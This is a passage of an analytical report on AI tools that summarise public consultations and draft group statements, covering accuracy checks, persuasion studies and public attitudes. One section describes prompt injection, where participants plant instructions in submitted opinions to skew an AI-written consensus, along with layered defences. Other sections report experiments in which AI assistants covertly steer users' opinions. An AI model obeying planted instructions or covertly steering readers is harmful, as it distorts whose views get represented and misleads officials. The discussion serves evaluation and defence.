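Small miscounts of common themes do the least harm to a text's legitimacy, although these are the errors F1 measures best. Even accurate counts are a poor guide to public opinion. The transport department's guidance tells analysts to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage, so the report will read the same if the software finds 4,500 mentions of parking instead of 5,000.

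Losing a rare but important objection is much more serious. The authority may have a legal duty to answer it, and the few people who raised it may be the only ones who knew about the problem. These losses can happen when the software builds and merges the theme list, so checking the labels afterwards will not reveal them. An official who has not seen the software's list could write a separate one after reading 100 to 200 responses, the number the transport department recommends for drawing up a list by hand. Comparing the two lists would show what the software had merged or dropped, and the software's list could not have anchored the official's judgement.

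Even a large random sample is a poor test of how well the software finds rare points. If 50 of 5,000 responses mention lorries, a sample of 500 will contain only about five, too few to tell whether the software finds 40% or 80% of such mentions. Once officials know an objection exists, they can search all the responses for words such as "lorry" and "school" and check how many of the results have the right label. To find objections they don't know about, they still have to read the long submissions and the responses that fit no theme.

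AI summaries probably reverse people's meaning less often than they leave people out, but a reversal is worse for the person because the report counts them against their own side. In DSIT's early test, Consult and the senior adviser agreed about 85% of the time on whether a response supported the proposal. The human advisers did about as well, so many of the disagreements were probably over ambiguous responses. Many consultations also have a tick-box question on whether people agree. Officials can compare the answers with the software's classification and read every response where the two conflict.

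Invented reasons are easier to find. For each reason a summary attributes to respondents, an official can ask for three or four responses that give it. If nobody can produce them, the sentence should be cut. Newer models will probably misread and embellish less than those in these tests, nearly all of which date from 2025 or earlier, but they will still have to shorten thousands of responses to a few pages, and someone will have to decide what can be left out.

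Respondents and campaign groups could do some of this checking if they had the responses. When a member of parliament asked about the evidence sent to the water commission, a minister replied that the commission would decide whether to publish it (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Water Commission*). Without the other responses, a respondent can check only whether the summary includes their own point, not how many other people made it.

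## Whether an AI draft steers the people it speaks for

Members of an assembly read a draft while they are still making up their minds, so it may change their opinions. If it does and they then approve it, the draft has helped to form the group opinion it is supposed to report. Respondents to a consultation, by contrast, have already given their views by the time an official checks a summary against their responses.

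An AI draft can steer the people it speaks for in three ways. Its wording may influence its readers, the software's designers may have made choices that favour some outcomes, or an outsider may have manipulated the material the model reads.

### When influence is a fault

Assemblies exist partly to change minds. If a member learns from a draft that closing Mill Street would strand a disabled neighbour, and then asks for an exception, the draft has served that purpose. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* also counts it as a benefit when accurate information from an AI changes someone's view. The post introduces DeliberationBench, which uses deliberative polls as the standard for assessing an AI's influence. In these polls, a random sample of people read balanced briefings, discuss an issue, and answer the same questions before and after.

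Such a comparison can show whether an AI shifts people's views roughly as a good discussion would, but not whether a particular person had a good reason to change their mind. A more useful test for a draft is whether people would stand by their change of mind if they knew what had caused it. Someone persuaded by a neighbour's argument usually would, but someone persuaded by a reason the model had invented, or by a slant its designers had built in, might want to reconsider.

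In a consultation, a summary can steer mainly the officials and ministers who read it. They may be easier to steer than assembly members because they haven't submitted a response of their own to compare with the summary.

### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this problem in "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes", a letter about the Habermas Machine published in *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the philosophy lab MINT, they are concerned that participants judged the machine's work partly by how objective it seemed. Participants may have trusted it because they misunderstood how much depended on its designers' choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how such perceptions affect the results. The machine's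 designers do not appear to have published a reply.

Tessler and colleagues report that trial participants rated the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. This result fits the concern, but it doesn't show that the impression of neutrality changed anyone's view.

Other research suggests that it could. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had people discuss common misconceptions about economics with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. If suspicion protects people from being swayed, those who trust an AI without good reason are probably more easily swayed. Researchers could test Cohen and Kugelberg's explanation by telling a random half of the participants how the machine's models are trained and how the winning drafts are chosen, then comparing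 how much each half's views change.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The clearest evidence that AI wording can change its users' opinions comes from experiments in which people write with a biased assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

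People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position it favoured as people who wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Laziness explains part of the effect on the writing, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant's suggestions most. But those who spent four to six minutes also wrote more in line with the suggestions. Even when the suggestions contradicted their view, only 30% of people noticed that they were unbalanced.

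Some of these people may have learned from the suggestions. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, helps to separate learning from other influences. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions in favour of testing as they typed, while others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they began. The suggestions shifted people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. They also shifted the views of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

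New arguments don't seem to be the whole explanation, since the list worked less well. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason: people who write with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and extend the ones it presents. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism.

A second experiment with 1,097 people found similar shifts in views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking and genetically modified organisms. Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether beforehand or afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". A note at the top of a draft saying that AI wrote it is therefore unlikely to reduce the effect much.

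These experiments apply only partly to drafting. The researchers deliberately made the assistants strongly biased, and the suggestions appeared before people had finished a thought, whereas the Habermas Machine writes its statements after everyone has written down an opinion. The results are more relevant to tools that help participants write their contributions. Organisers who offer such tools could ask people to write something unaided first. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

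Asking people to write their own text before they see an AI draft is not a complete safeguard, as Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

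Other people, who did not know which versions came from AI, thought the writers held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points) when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. The distortion across all the scales was smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from the full paragraph.

If an assembly let members polish their contributions this way, it could look more divided and more certain than it is, even before anyone drafted a group statement. The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. One likely reason for the difference is that Röttger and colleagues' models always started from a stance the writer had already stated.

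### What the persuasion experiments add

A chatbot used to persuade can influence people much more than a writing assistant can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved their opinions by about 14 points out of 100, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8. In a separate test, AI increased charity donations, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

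The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

A group statement contains far less material than such a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI wrote 294 words in one reply, more than twice the length of the Habermas Machine's average statement, and could answer objections. A drafting model also isn't instructed to persuade anyone. The 14 points are therefore a poor estimate of a draft's effect, though the finding about claims is a reason to watch for long drafts full of supporting facts.

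Covert persuasion had a much weaker effect than open persuasion in a study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 US voters to use it. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers measured opinion by whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale based on three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant.

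The chatbot's one-point effect may not be a good guide to how far a slanted draft would move people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention. Everyone in an assembly reads the draft, which is always on the topic. But rarity explains only part of the weak result, since people who gave the chatbot more openings received more of its arguments and moved no further. Its remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in conversations where it came up.

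Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to drafting. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced view and others a more positive one. The table compares the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's opinions are spread.

| What people did | What the AI did | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a post about social media (Jakesch and colleagues) | Suggested sentences for one side | 0.19 to 0.22 |
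| Discussed social media because the task required it (Velez and colleagues) | Gave a positive view without saying so | 0.17 |
| Used a chatbot for eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Argued in passing when it could | 0.03 |
| Had one conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | Argued openly | 0.36 |

Hidden influence had about half the effect of open argument when the task guaranteed that people encountered the slant. A deliberately slanted draft might have a similar effect, though a draft is shorter than a conversation and assembly members can criticise it. A draft that nobody tried to slant should have less effect.

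When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assembly that votes an hour after reading a persuasive draft would record the effect before it has had time to fade. Leaving a week between the draft and the vote would let some of it wear off.

### Whether seeking agreement makes a text vague

The designers of a drafting tool can steer a group without favouring either side of the argument. If they design the software to find the statement that people will agree with most, it may produce statements too vague to object to. Suppose five people rate two statements about Mill Street from 1 to 7.

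| Statement | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars at weekends | 7, 7, 6, 2, 2 | 24 |
| Make the street better for everyone | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 |

The vague statement wins if statements are ranked by their total rating or by the rating of the least satisfied person. The closure wins a majority vote by three to two. If the vague statement wins, the council decides what "better" means, so the choice of rule has moved power from the group to the officials.

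The example assumes that vague wording wins over opponents. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected to find this in real data and did not. They measured how vague a text is by asking a varied set of raters whether it permits each of several specific actions. If a share x of the raters' judgements say that it does, the score for that action is

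4x(1 − x),

and the text's score is the average over all the actions. Take the phrase "protect local traders". If 15 of 30 raters think it allows delivery vans on a Saturday and 15 do not, the score for that action is 1, the maximum. If 27 think it does, the score is 0.36.

The researchers applied the measure to comments from four Polis conversations, one in Taiwan and three in Austria. Vaguer comments did not reliably win more support across the two opinion groups. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, vaguer ones received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. In the Mill Street example, the vague statement's ratings would then be closer to 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2. It would lose under the majority rule and the adding rule, and do no better for the least satisfied person.

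This is encouraging, but it is a correlation, and the raters were language models. Dong and colleagues also asked people to rate one set of texts, and the models' scores correlated only moderately with the people's scores (0.48). The evidence from Habermolt points the other way, since the winning statements there were harder for officials to act on. But AI agents cast those votes, and they may tolerate bland wording more than people do. On balance, a tool designed to find agreement may well produce vague texts, but nobody has shown that people agree because the texts are vague.

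Designers can also ask for specific wording. The 2025 version of *Generative Social Choice* tells its model to write a "single, clear stance" in great detail, and sets a minimum length. This makes sense for a slate of several statements, each representing people who agree. In a single statement for a divided group, the same instruction could make the model pick a side. The rubric for *Agora* scores quality separately from support, because a sentence such as "the wage should be fair" may be popular but vague.

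A preference for agreement for its own sake is harder to spot than vagueness. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, groups with an AI facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages aimed at consensus than groups without one, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. They may have settled their differences, or the facilitator may have made it awkward to keep disagreeing.

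Röttger and colleagues' results give developers a reason not to optimize AI drafts for people's approval. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using a specially trained model to choose among several AI versions cut it by 55%, but people then preferred the AI text to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%. Training a drafting model on people's approval may therefore train it to exaggerate, even though the same people say they object to exaggeration.

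### Instructions planted in an opinion

A participant can also try to steer the draft by including instructions to the model in a submitted opinion, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and people's opinions as text, so it may fail to distinguish them and follow the participant's instructions.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies such attacks on AI-written group statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. The planted text can amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus. How well it works depends on how opinion in the group is divided and on the attacker's rhetorical strategy. An organiser therefore can't show that a tool is safe by testing it with one attack on one group.

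The thesis also examines a layered defence. One component looks for planted instructions, another turns opinions into a structured form, and reinforcement learning trains the model to resist attacks. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that reasoning makes models more robust. A structured record of someone's stance and reasons leaves less room for a hidden command, but it can also lose nuance. The detector can make mistakes, so a person should review each flagged contribution before anyone excludes it. Otherwise, a resident with an unusual writing style could lose their say.

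Members of a small group have some protection because they read the drafts and can reject a strange one. They are less likely to notice a slight bias, especially if every draft comes from the same manipulated input. A public consultation is more exposed, since anyone can respond and nobody votes on the summary. An official who reads a random sample of responses will probably miss the one that contains an instruction to the AI.

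Officials could make the attack easier to detect by randomly dividing the responses into ten batches and having the model summarise each separately. A single planted instruction can directly affect only its own batch, so if one summary differs sharply from the other nine, someone should read that batch. Officials would have to compare the summaries before merging them, because otherwise the damage could spread to the final text.

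### How to tell learning from steering

Surveying people before and after they read a draft can show whether their opinions changed, but not whether they learned from one another or followed the draft. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to produce several different texts from the same opinions and randomly assign participants to read one of them.

Suppose residents have written 20 opinions about closing Mill Street, and half of a large sample supports the closure before reading anything. One group reads a draft that begins with the reasons for closing the street. A second group reads a draft that contains the same reasons but begins with those against. A third group reads only the 20 original opinions.

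| Text | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with the reasons for closure first | 50% | 60% |
| Draft with the reasons against closure first | 50% | 56% |
| Original opinions only | 50% | 57% |

Support rises by at least six points whatever people read, so most of the change probably comes from the residents' reasons. The two drafts differ only in the order of those reasons, so the four-point gap in support between their readers is steering. If one draft had included an extra reason, the gap could have come from readers learning something new. Two drafts by the same model may share a slant that comparing them would not reveal, which is why some people need to read the original opinions instead.

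This test would need roughly 2,400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap, or fewer if researchers measured opinions on a finer scale. No single assembly could run it, so developers would have to do so before they offered a tool to organisers, on several topics and with the settings the organisers would use.

The existing evidence falls short of this. In the Habermas Machine trials, people did not tend to move towards the side that the statements favoured, but the researchers had not assigned that slant at random. The fifth study by Röttger and colleagues comes closest. In it, 7,996 people gave their opinions on political proposals before and after reading paragraphs about them, some by human writers and some by AI working from the same writers' input. The AI's paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than the human-written ones on a 100-point scale.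 This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed the impression a writer gave, with no detectable advantage where it had changed that impression only slightly.

Some of this may be learning, since readers in the main study found the AI's paragraphs much more informative. But if the model added the information, readers learned from the model rather than from the person whose opinion they thought they were reading. Each paragraph also represented only one writer's opinion, and the readers were outsiders. No one appears to have run the same experiment using a group's statement, with the people it represents as the readers.

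## What the public thinks of AI in these processes

People might refuse to accept an AI-drafted text even if it is faithful and free of slant. Findings on perceived legitimacy depend a great deal on whom researchers ask. People who only imagine a discussion run with AI tend to expect less of it than of one run by humans. Those who have taken part in one are often content, but this group includes only people who agreed to join and stayed to the end.

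### The AI penalty

The most careful evidence about people who have not taken part comes from Germany. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults in February 2025, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, drawn at random from a set of twelve. In three of the descriptions AI would do the task, and in the other three humans would. The wording was otherwise nearly identical, so any difference in reactions should come from who was doing the task.

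| Part of the process | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and agenda | Select a balanced group of participants; identify topics |
| Information and arguments | Summarise contributions; highlight key arguments; map arguments and areas of agreement; aggregate opinions |
| Moderation | Check facts; flag disruptive behaviour; assess tone and authenticity |
| Facilitation | Use game-like features to encourage critical thinking; translate; present opposing perspectives through role-play |

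After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining such a session. They also rated its likely quality by responding to five statements about whether people like them would be heard, whether the process was fair, whether they trusted it, whether it left room for diverse views and whether it would help identify the best policy.

| Share of ratings above the midpoint | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
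|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the "AI penalty". On average, AI lowered interest by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale and expected quality by 0.29. Both effects are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. But the share of people interested fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, so an organiser who needs volunteers would lose about one in six of those who would otherwise have been interested.

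Respondents were especially hesitant about AI handling information and arguments, which is where researchers and organisers see the most promise. However, they rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts, possibly because people can look up a fact themselves, whereas a summary depends on somebody's judgement of what matters.

None of the twelve tasks involved writing a group's final text or making a decision for it. The closest was aggregating opinions "to reflect collective decisions", so we cannot infer from the experiment how large the penalty would be for an AI draft. The descriptions also left out whether a person would check the AI's work and whether participants could reject it.

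Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked respondents who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI-run session to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. These percentages depend on how a language model sorted the answers into themes.

### Who would stay away

The penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI for society, and larger among those who saw more risks. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. The penalty was also smaller among people inclined to attribute human qualities to AI, for example by agreeing that it could develop a sense of humour. People who used AI more often were slightly less put off taking part, but did not expect better quality than others did.

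The results for interest in taking part show how these attitudes combine. Someone with average attitudes has a penalty of 0.30 points. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived benefits reduces it by 0.07, each extra point for attributing human qualities reduces it by 0.10, and each point less of perceived risk reduces it by 0.13. For a person one point more favourable than average on all three, the penalty is therefore

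0.30 − 0.07 − 0.10 − 0.13 = 0.

For someone one point less favourable on all three, it doubles to 0.60.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that using AI in public discussions could create a new "deliberative divide", in which people sceptical of AI withdraw from them. Organisers already struggle to recruit people with little interest in politics. The new divide would depend on beliefs about AI rather than education or income, so a group could match the population on every trait used in the selection lottery and still contain too few sceptics.

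Suppose half of a population is sceptical of AI, and 47% of each half would volunteer for an assembly run by humans. If the use of AI lowers the sceptics' rate to 33% and leaves the other half's unchanged, the overall rate falls to 40%, as it did in the experiment. Sceptics would then make up 41% of the volunteers instead of half. Their underrepresentation would matter most in an assembly on AI policy, but it could also affect how closely members examine an AI draft on any subject.

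If people sceptical of AI are less likely to volunteer for a citizens' assembly, organisers could ask volunteers about AI when they register and balance the group on their answers. They could not do this in a public consultation, because nobody selects the respondents. The sceptics would be missing, and even an accurate summary of the responses would not reveal it. Leaving AI out of an assembly's invitation would protect recruitment, but people who learned about it at the first meeting would have lost the chance to decide whether to take part on those terms.

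The size of the divide in practice is uncertain. Respondents were stating their interest in a hypothetical event, which required no commitment. Income and education did not predict their interest, perhaps because a lack of time or money stops people only when they have to attend. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing whether people accept real invitations. They also caution that attitudes may differ outside Germany and could harden or soften as AI becomes more common.

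### Comfort with AI in consultations

British research on consultations has found more favourable views of AI, though it comes from small discussion groups. The earliest substantial example is the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), which a research company produced before the department built its analysis tool. In July and August 2023, 71 members of the public attended three-hour workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow. They watched a demonstration of ChatGPT and discussed two proposed uses of AI, analysing consultation responses and drafting replies to letters and emails.

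Most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses. They saw this as data analysis, which they expected AI to do well, and they didn't expect a personal reply. They were less comfortable with AI drafting replies to people's letters because they doubted it could show empathy. Comfort varied between places, and participants in Glasgow worried more about job losses than those in London or Newport.

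Participants' main concern about using AI in consultations was accuracy. They wondered whether it would understand sarcasm, slang, spelling mistakes or a long response that made several points. Some also expected civil servants to become complacent and stop checking its work properly. Under the department's proposal, officials would still write the final response, and many participants made their support conditional on this kind of human involvement. They also wanted the department to disclose its use of AI and to say that a person had checked the result.

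This research provides little evidence about the people who answer consultations. Most workshop participants had hardly any experience of them, and the researchers concluded that the subject was unlikely to provoke strong reactions outside a research setting. They also interviewed ten members of the public who had dealt with government, but only five had responded to a consultation. In nine interviews with transport organisations, some organisations thought that government replies were late because ministers disliked the results, which faster analysis would not change.

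In its 2025 evaluation, the Department for Transport calls consultation analysis an "obvious use case" and supports building its tool by citing 2023 research that found the public receptive. But participants in that research had accepted a process with human checks, not software alone. In the process the department now recommends, officials review the list of themes but need not check the labels on individual responses. Nobody asked the 2023 participants whether they would accept this arrangement, and they were commenting on much older AI.

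People who often respond to consultations may be harder to persuade about AI than the general public. *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Green, Lord and colleagues, reports on two focus groups held in Cambridge in January 2025. One had ten members of the public, including three local councillors. The other had 14 people from organisations such as planning agents, residents' associations and public bodies. Both groups discussed using AI to summarise comments on local plans. Most of the public group supported this if people remained involved throughout and the planning service was open about how the tool worked. The other group was more cautious, and its most vocal sceptics were planning agents and groups that often submitted comments. Many of the organisations' representatives wrongly assumed that the public would be entirely against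 the idea.

The frequent respondents complained that they might spend many hours writing a submission, only for AI to summarise it in seconds without anyone reading it. Some thought this would discourage people from sending evidence or long documents. If so, a consultation could lose evidence like the accident data that the Dulwich residents sent to Lambeth, even if the number of responses hardly fell.

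Both groups judged AI more harshly than the existing process. Many participants said they would be reassured if they could approve the summary of their own submission, and most did not know that planning officers already sent people summaries to check. One participant said they might be frustrated to see a long report reduced to a short summary, which officers also already did. Green and colleagues see this as a sign of general suspicion towards the technology. It could equally mean that participants learned how consultations work by discussing AI and disliked what they learned, in which case their complaints also apply to human summaries.

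Participants in these workshops were more comfortable with AI than respondents to national surveys. A 2024 Office for National Statistics survey, cited by the Department for Transport, found that only 30% of adults would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a later survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all. These questions covered everything from health to social care. Someone can distrust the government with AI in general and still be content for it to sort comments on a bus timetable, especially after an official has explained the safeguards. But most people who receive a consultation notice will not have had the three hours of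 explanation that workshop participants had.

### The conditions residents set

In July 2025, before Camden Council began its online exercise on social care, it held two workshops with residents on using AI to involve large numbers of people. According to the council, residents saw demonstrations of several tools and heard an early version of its plan. They valued AI as a quick and affordable way to process large amounts of data, but were concerned about accuracy, legitimacy, environmental costs, support for people who find technology difficult, and openness. Afterwards, they supported the trial and asked the council to share what it learned. The council does not report how many people attended or how many disagreed, so the workshops are better evidence of what worries residents than of how widely they support AI.

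A longer exercise in Cambridgeshire produced more detailed conditions. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, commissioned it to guide the choice and design of AI projects for local government. In November 2025, 95 residents discussed possible uses of AI online over five days, and 29 of them then met for a workshop. ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* lists processing consultation responses among the uses that residents themselves suggested, along with counting votes in local elections.

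Participants' support was conditional. They worried that AI summaries of comments on planning applications would leave out minority voices and details. They wanted planning officers to have the original comments to weigh up who was objecting and why, particularly where an objector had a vested interest. Many also said that AI should never make final decisions. After further discussion, some groups limited this to decisions that directly affect people's lives, and could imagine AI sending out a team to mend a pothole.

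Participants also said that using AI without residents' knowledge and consent was a red line. Most proposals for consultations require only disclosure, which a notice on the web page would achieve. Consent is a stronger condition because people must be able to refuse. An authority could add a tick-box for people who want an official, not a model, to analyse their response. This would create little extra work if few people ticked it, and if many did, the authority would learn something about public acceptance that it could not learn from an opinion poll.

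Twenty-six of the residents returned in May 2026 to examine six projects that ai@cam had chosen to support. None of the six analysed public consultations. The closest, SHIFT, would help planning officers analyse about 150 questionnaires a year from developers, agents and housebuilders. ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026) reports that participants liked SHIFT partly because the information was not sensitive. They also liked the idea that respondents could correct the AI's summary. One wanted to be able to reply "oh no I didn't mean that" or sign the summary off. But participants still feared that the analysis would favour the majority view and miss unusual circumstances.

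By then, they had become more worried about energy and water use, lost jobs and dependence on large American companies. Many assumed that every AI system worked like ChatGPT. They were surprised to learn that one project, a tool for processing planning maps, used little energy and didn't rely on a language model. That resolved some of their objections to the map tool, but it wouldn't resolve the same objections to consultation tools such as Consult, which rely on a language model.

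The residents' final list of conditions included a named person responsible for each use of AI, outputs that people can trace and correct, and an accessible way to challenge decisions. These conditions closely match what is already expected of officials under the law and the published principles, although the residents started from their own experience of council services.

The dialogue may also have made its participants more favourable to AI than people who did not take part. They met the researchers, questioned them and saw that their earlier concerns had influenced which projects received support. One called it "a breath of fresh air" to have been listened to. Their goodwill towards the process is hard to separate from approval of the technology, and a council that buys a tool without consulting residents should not expect the same response.

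### What people think after taking part

People who have used these systems usually rate them well. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials preferred its statements to those of briefly trained amateurs, and Camden's panel members were satisfied with their final text. In Camden's open rounds, 71% of the 896 residents who completed the evaluation after the first round gave the Remesh platform four or five stars, as did 78% of the 542 who completed it after the third.

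These ratings do not contradict the AI penalty, because researchers collected them from different people at a different point. Of the 1,123 people who started Camden's third round, 564 finished it, and most of those who dropped out left no rating. Residents were also rating their experience of using the platform. The council had decided not to use Remesh's predicted votes, so the ratings do not show that residents accepted an AI analysis. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but people who stay away because of AI will not have that experience.

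People who like the result are also easy to satisfy. A stricter test is whether people accept a decision as fair when it goes against them, which political scientists call "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this with 181 people in the US, who all voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

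The experiment had two parts, and participants did one, both or neither. In the first, an AI interviewed people by voice for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. In the second, participants explored a chart of people who had given such interviews, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on a person to read extracts from the interview and hear recordings of that person's voice.

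Among people who were not interviewed, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, though that result was less certain. Their views on the proposals did not measurably change. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who did not see the chart, but had no clear effect on most other measures.

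Among people who had been through the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had become more invested in the process and reacted more strongly when they lost. An authority that asks people for a long personal account may therefore lead them to expect more of it.

It is unclear how much of the effect came from AI. The chart showed participants other people's experiences, often in their own voices, which a human researcher could also have collected, though more slowly. The experiment had no human interviewer for comparison, and the AI did not write a group statement. In follow-up conversations, several people who had not seen the chart said they wanted to know who had voted for what and why. One described their trust as depending on the outcome: if a proposal passed, "they must have listened".

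### From opinion to legitimacy

The same experiment shows why acceptance cannot prove that a process is legitimate. The researchers selected real interviews for the chart to create a false majority that matched the result they planned to announce. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw mostly people who opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages were made up but decided that the process was genuine after hearing their own recording. This was reasonable in an experiment, but a council that did the same would be deceiving residents, and their greater trust would make the deception worse.

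Public acceptance can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. Most participants in the 2023 transport workshops had never answered a consultation and had little at stake in how officials analysed one. Even if they were comfortable with the use of AI, an authority still has a duty to someone who did respond and whose objection the software has lost. The workshops can show that a use of AI is unlikely to cause an outcry, which is useful for a department to know, but not that the authority has met that duty.

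Concluding that an AI summary is illegitimate because people dislike it is just as risky. Suppose 60% of residents say they would reject an AI summary of the responses about closing Mill Street to cars. If they fear that it will omit the disabled resident's objection, they have identified a possible fault in the procedure, and the council should test for it. If they wrongly believe that the software will make the decision, their dislike is no evidence against the summary, and the council should explain what the software does. Some may understand the process and still want a person to read what they wrote, as a matter of respect. Better accuracy figures would not address this concern, but a commitment to have an official read every response might.

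Even a mistaken objection can damage the procedure if it keeps people away. When residents don't respond because they wrongly think nobody will read what they send, the council gets a less complete picture of their views. Perceived legitimacy therefore affects procedural legitimacy mainly by changing who takes part. An authority cannot dismiss public distrust just because it can show that the distrust is misplaced.

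People in these studies were generally most comfortable when AI helped with sorting or other routine work, an official checked the result, and a named person made the decision. They objected most to AI making decisions about people's lives. A text written by AI for a group to adopt as its own falls between the two. None of these studies asked people to accept or reject such a text when a real decision depended on it.

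An authority could learn more by giving respondents to a live consultation the same accurate summary with one of three descriptions of how it was made. The descriptions would emphasise the official's drafting, the model's drafting or the final human check, so an official and a model would have to draft the summary together for all three to be true. Researchers could then compare reactions among people who liked the eventual decision and people who did not. They should also compare respondents whose main point appears in the summary with those whose main point does not, because people may accept a model's involvement only if the summary includes their view.

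## Consultation responses written by AI

Members of the public can also use language models to write consultation responses. A resident can give a chatbot a 200-page plan, ask how it would affect their street and send the council the letter it writes. A lobbying firm can produce letters for 20,000 supporters, or in the names of people who never agreed to send one. Officials may receive all of these as fluent, polite objections, but the letters are evidence for very different claims about what the public thinks.

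| Who is behind the response | What a summary can truthfully report | What may mislead readers |
|---|---|---|
| A person who used AI to express a view | That this person holds the view | Some of the reasons may be the model's |
| A campaign with real supporters | How many people backed the campaign, and its arguments | Varied wording can make one argument look like many independent ones |
| Nobody, or someone using another person's name without permission | The arguments, if officials can check them | Any count that includes the response |

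### Help with writing

Many people know something useful to a council but find it hard to put in writing, perhaps because they have dyslexia or English is their second language. A chatbot can explain a proposal, ask what worries them and turn a few dictated sentences in Polish into a clear English letter. This could make consultations fairer, because respondents tend to be affluent and well educated. Developers already pay consultants and lawyers to write for them, and nobody discounts their responses for that reason. However, no one appears to have measured whether AI has brought in people who would not otherwise have responded.

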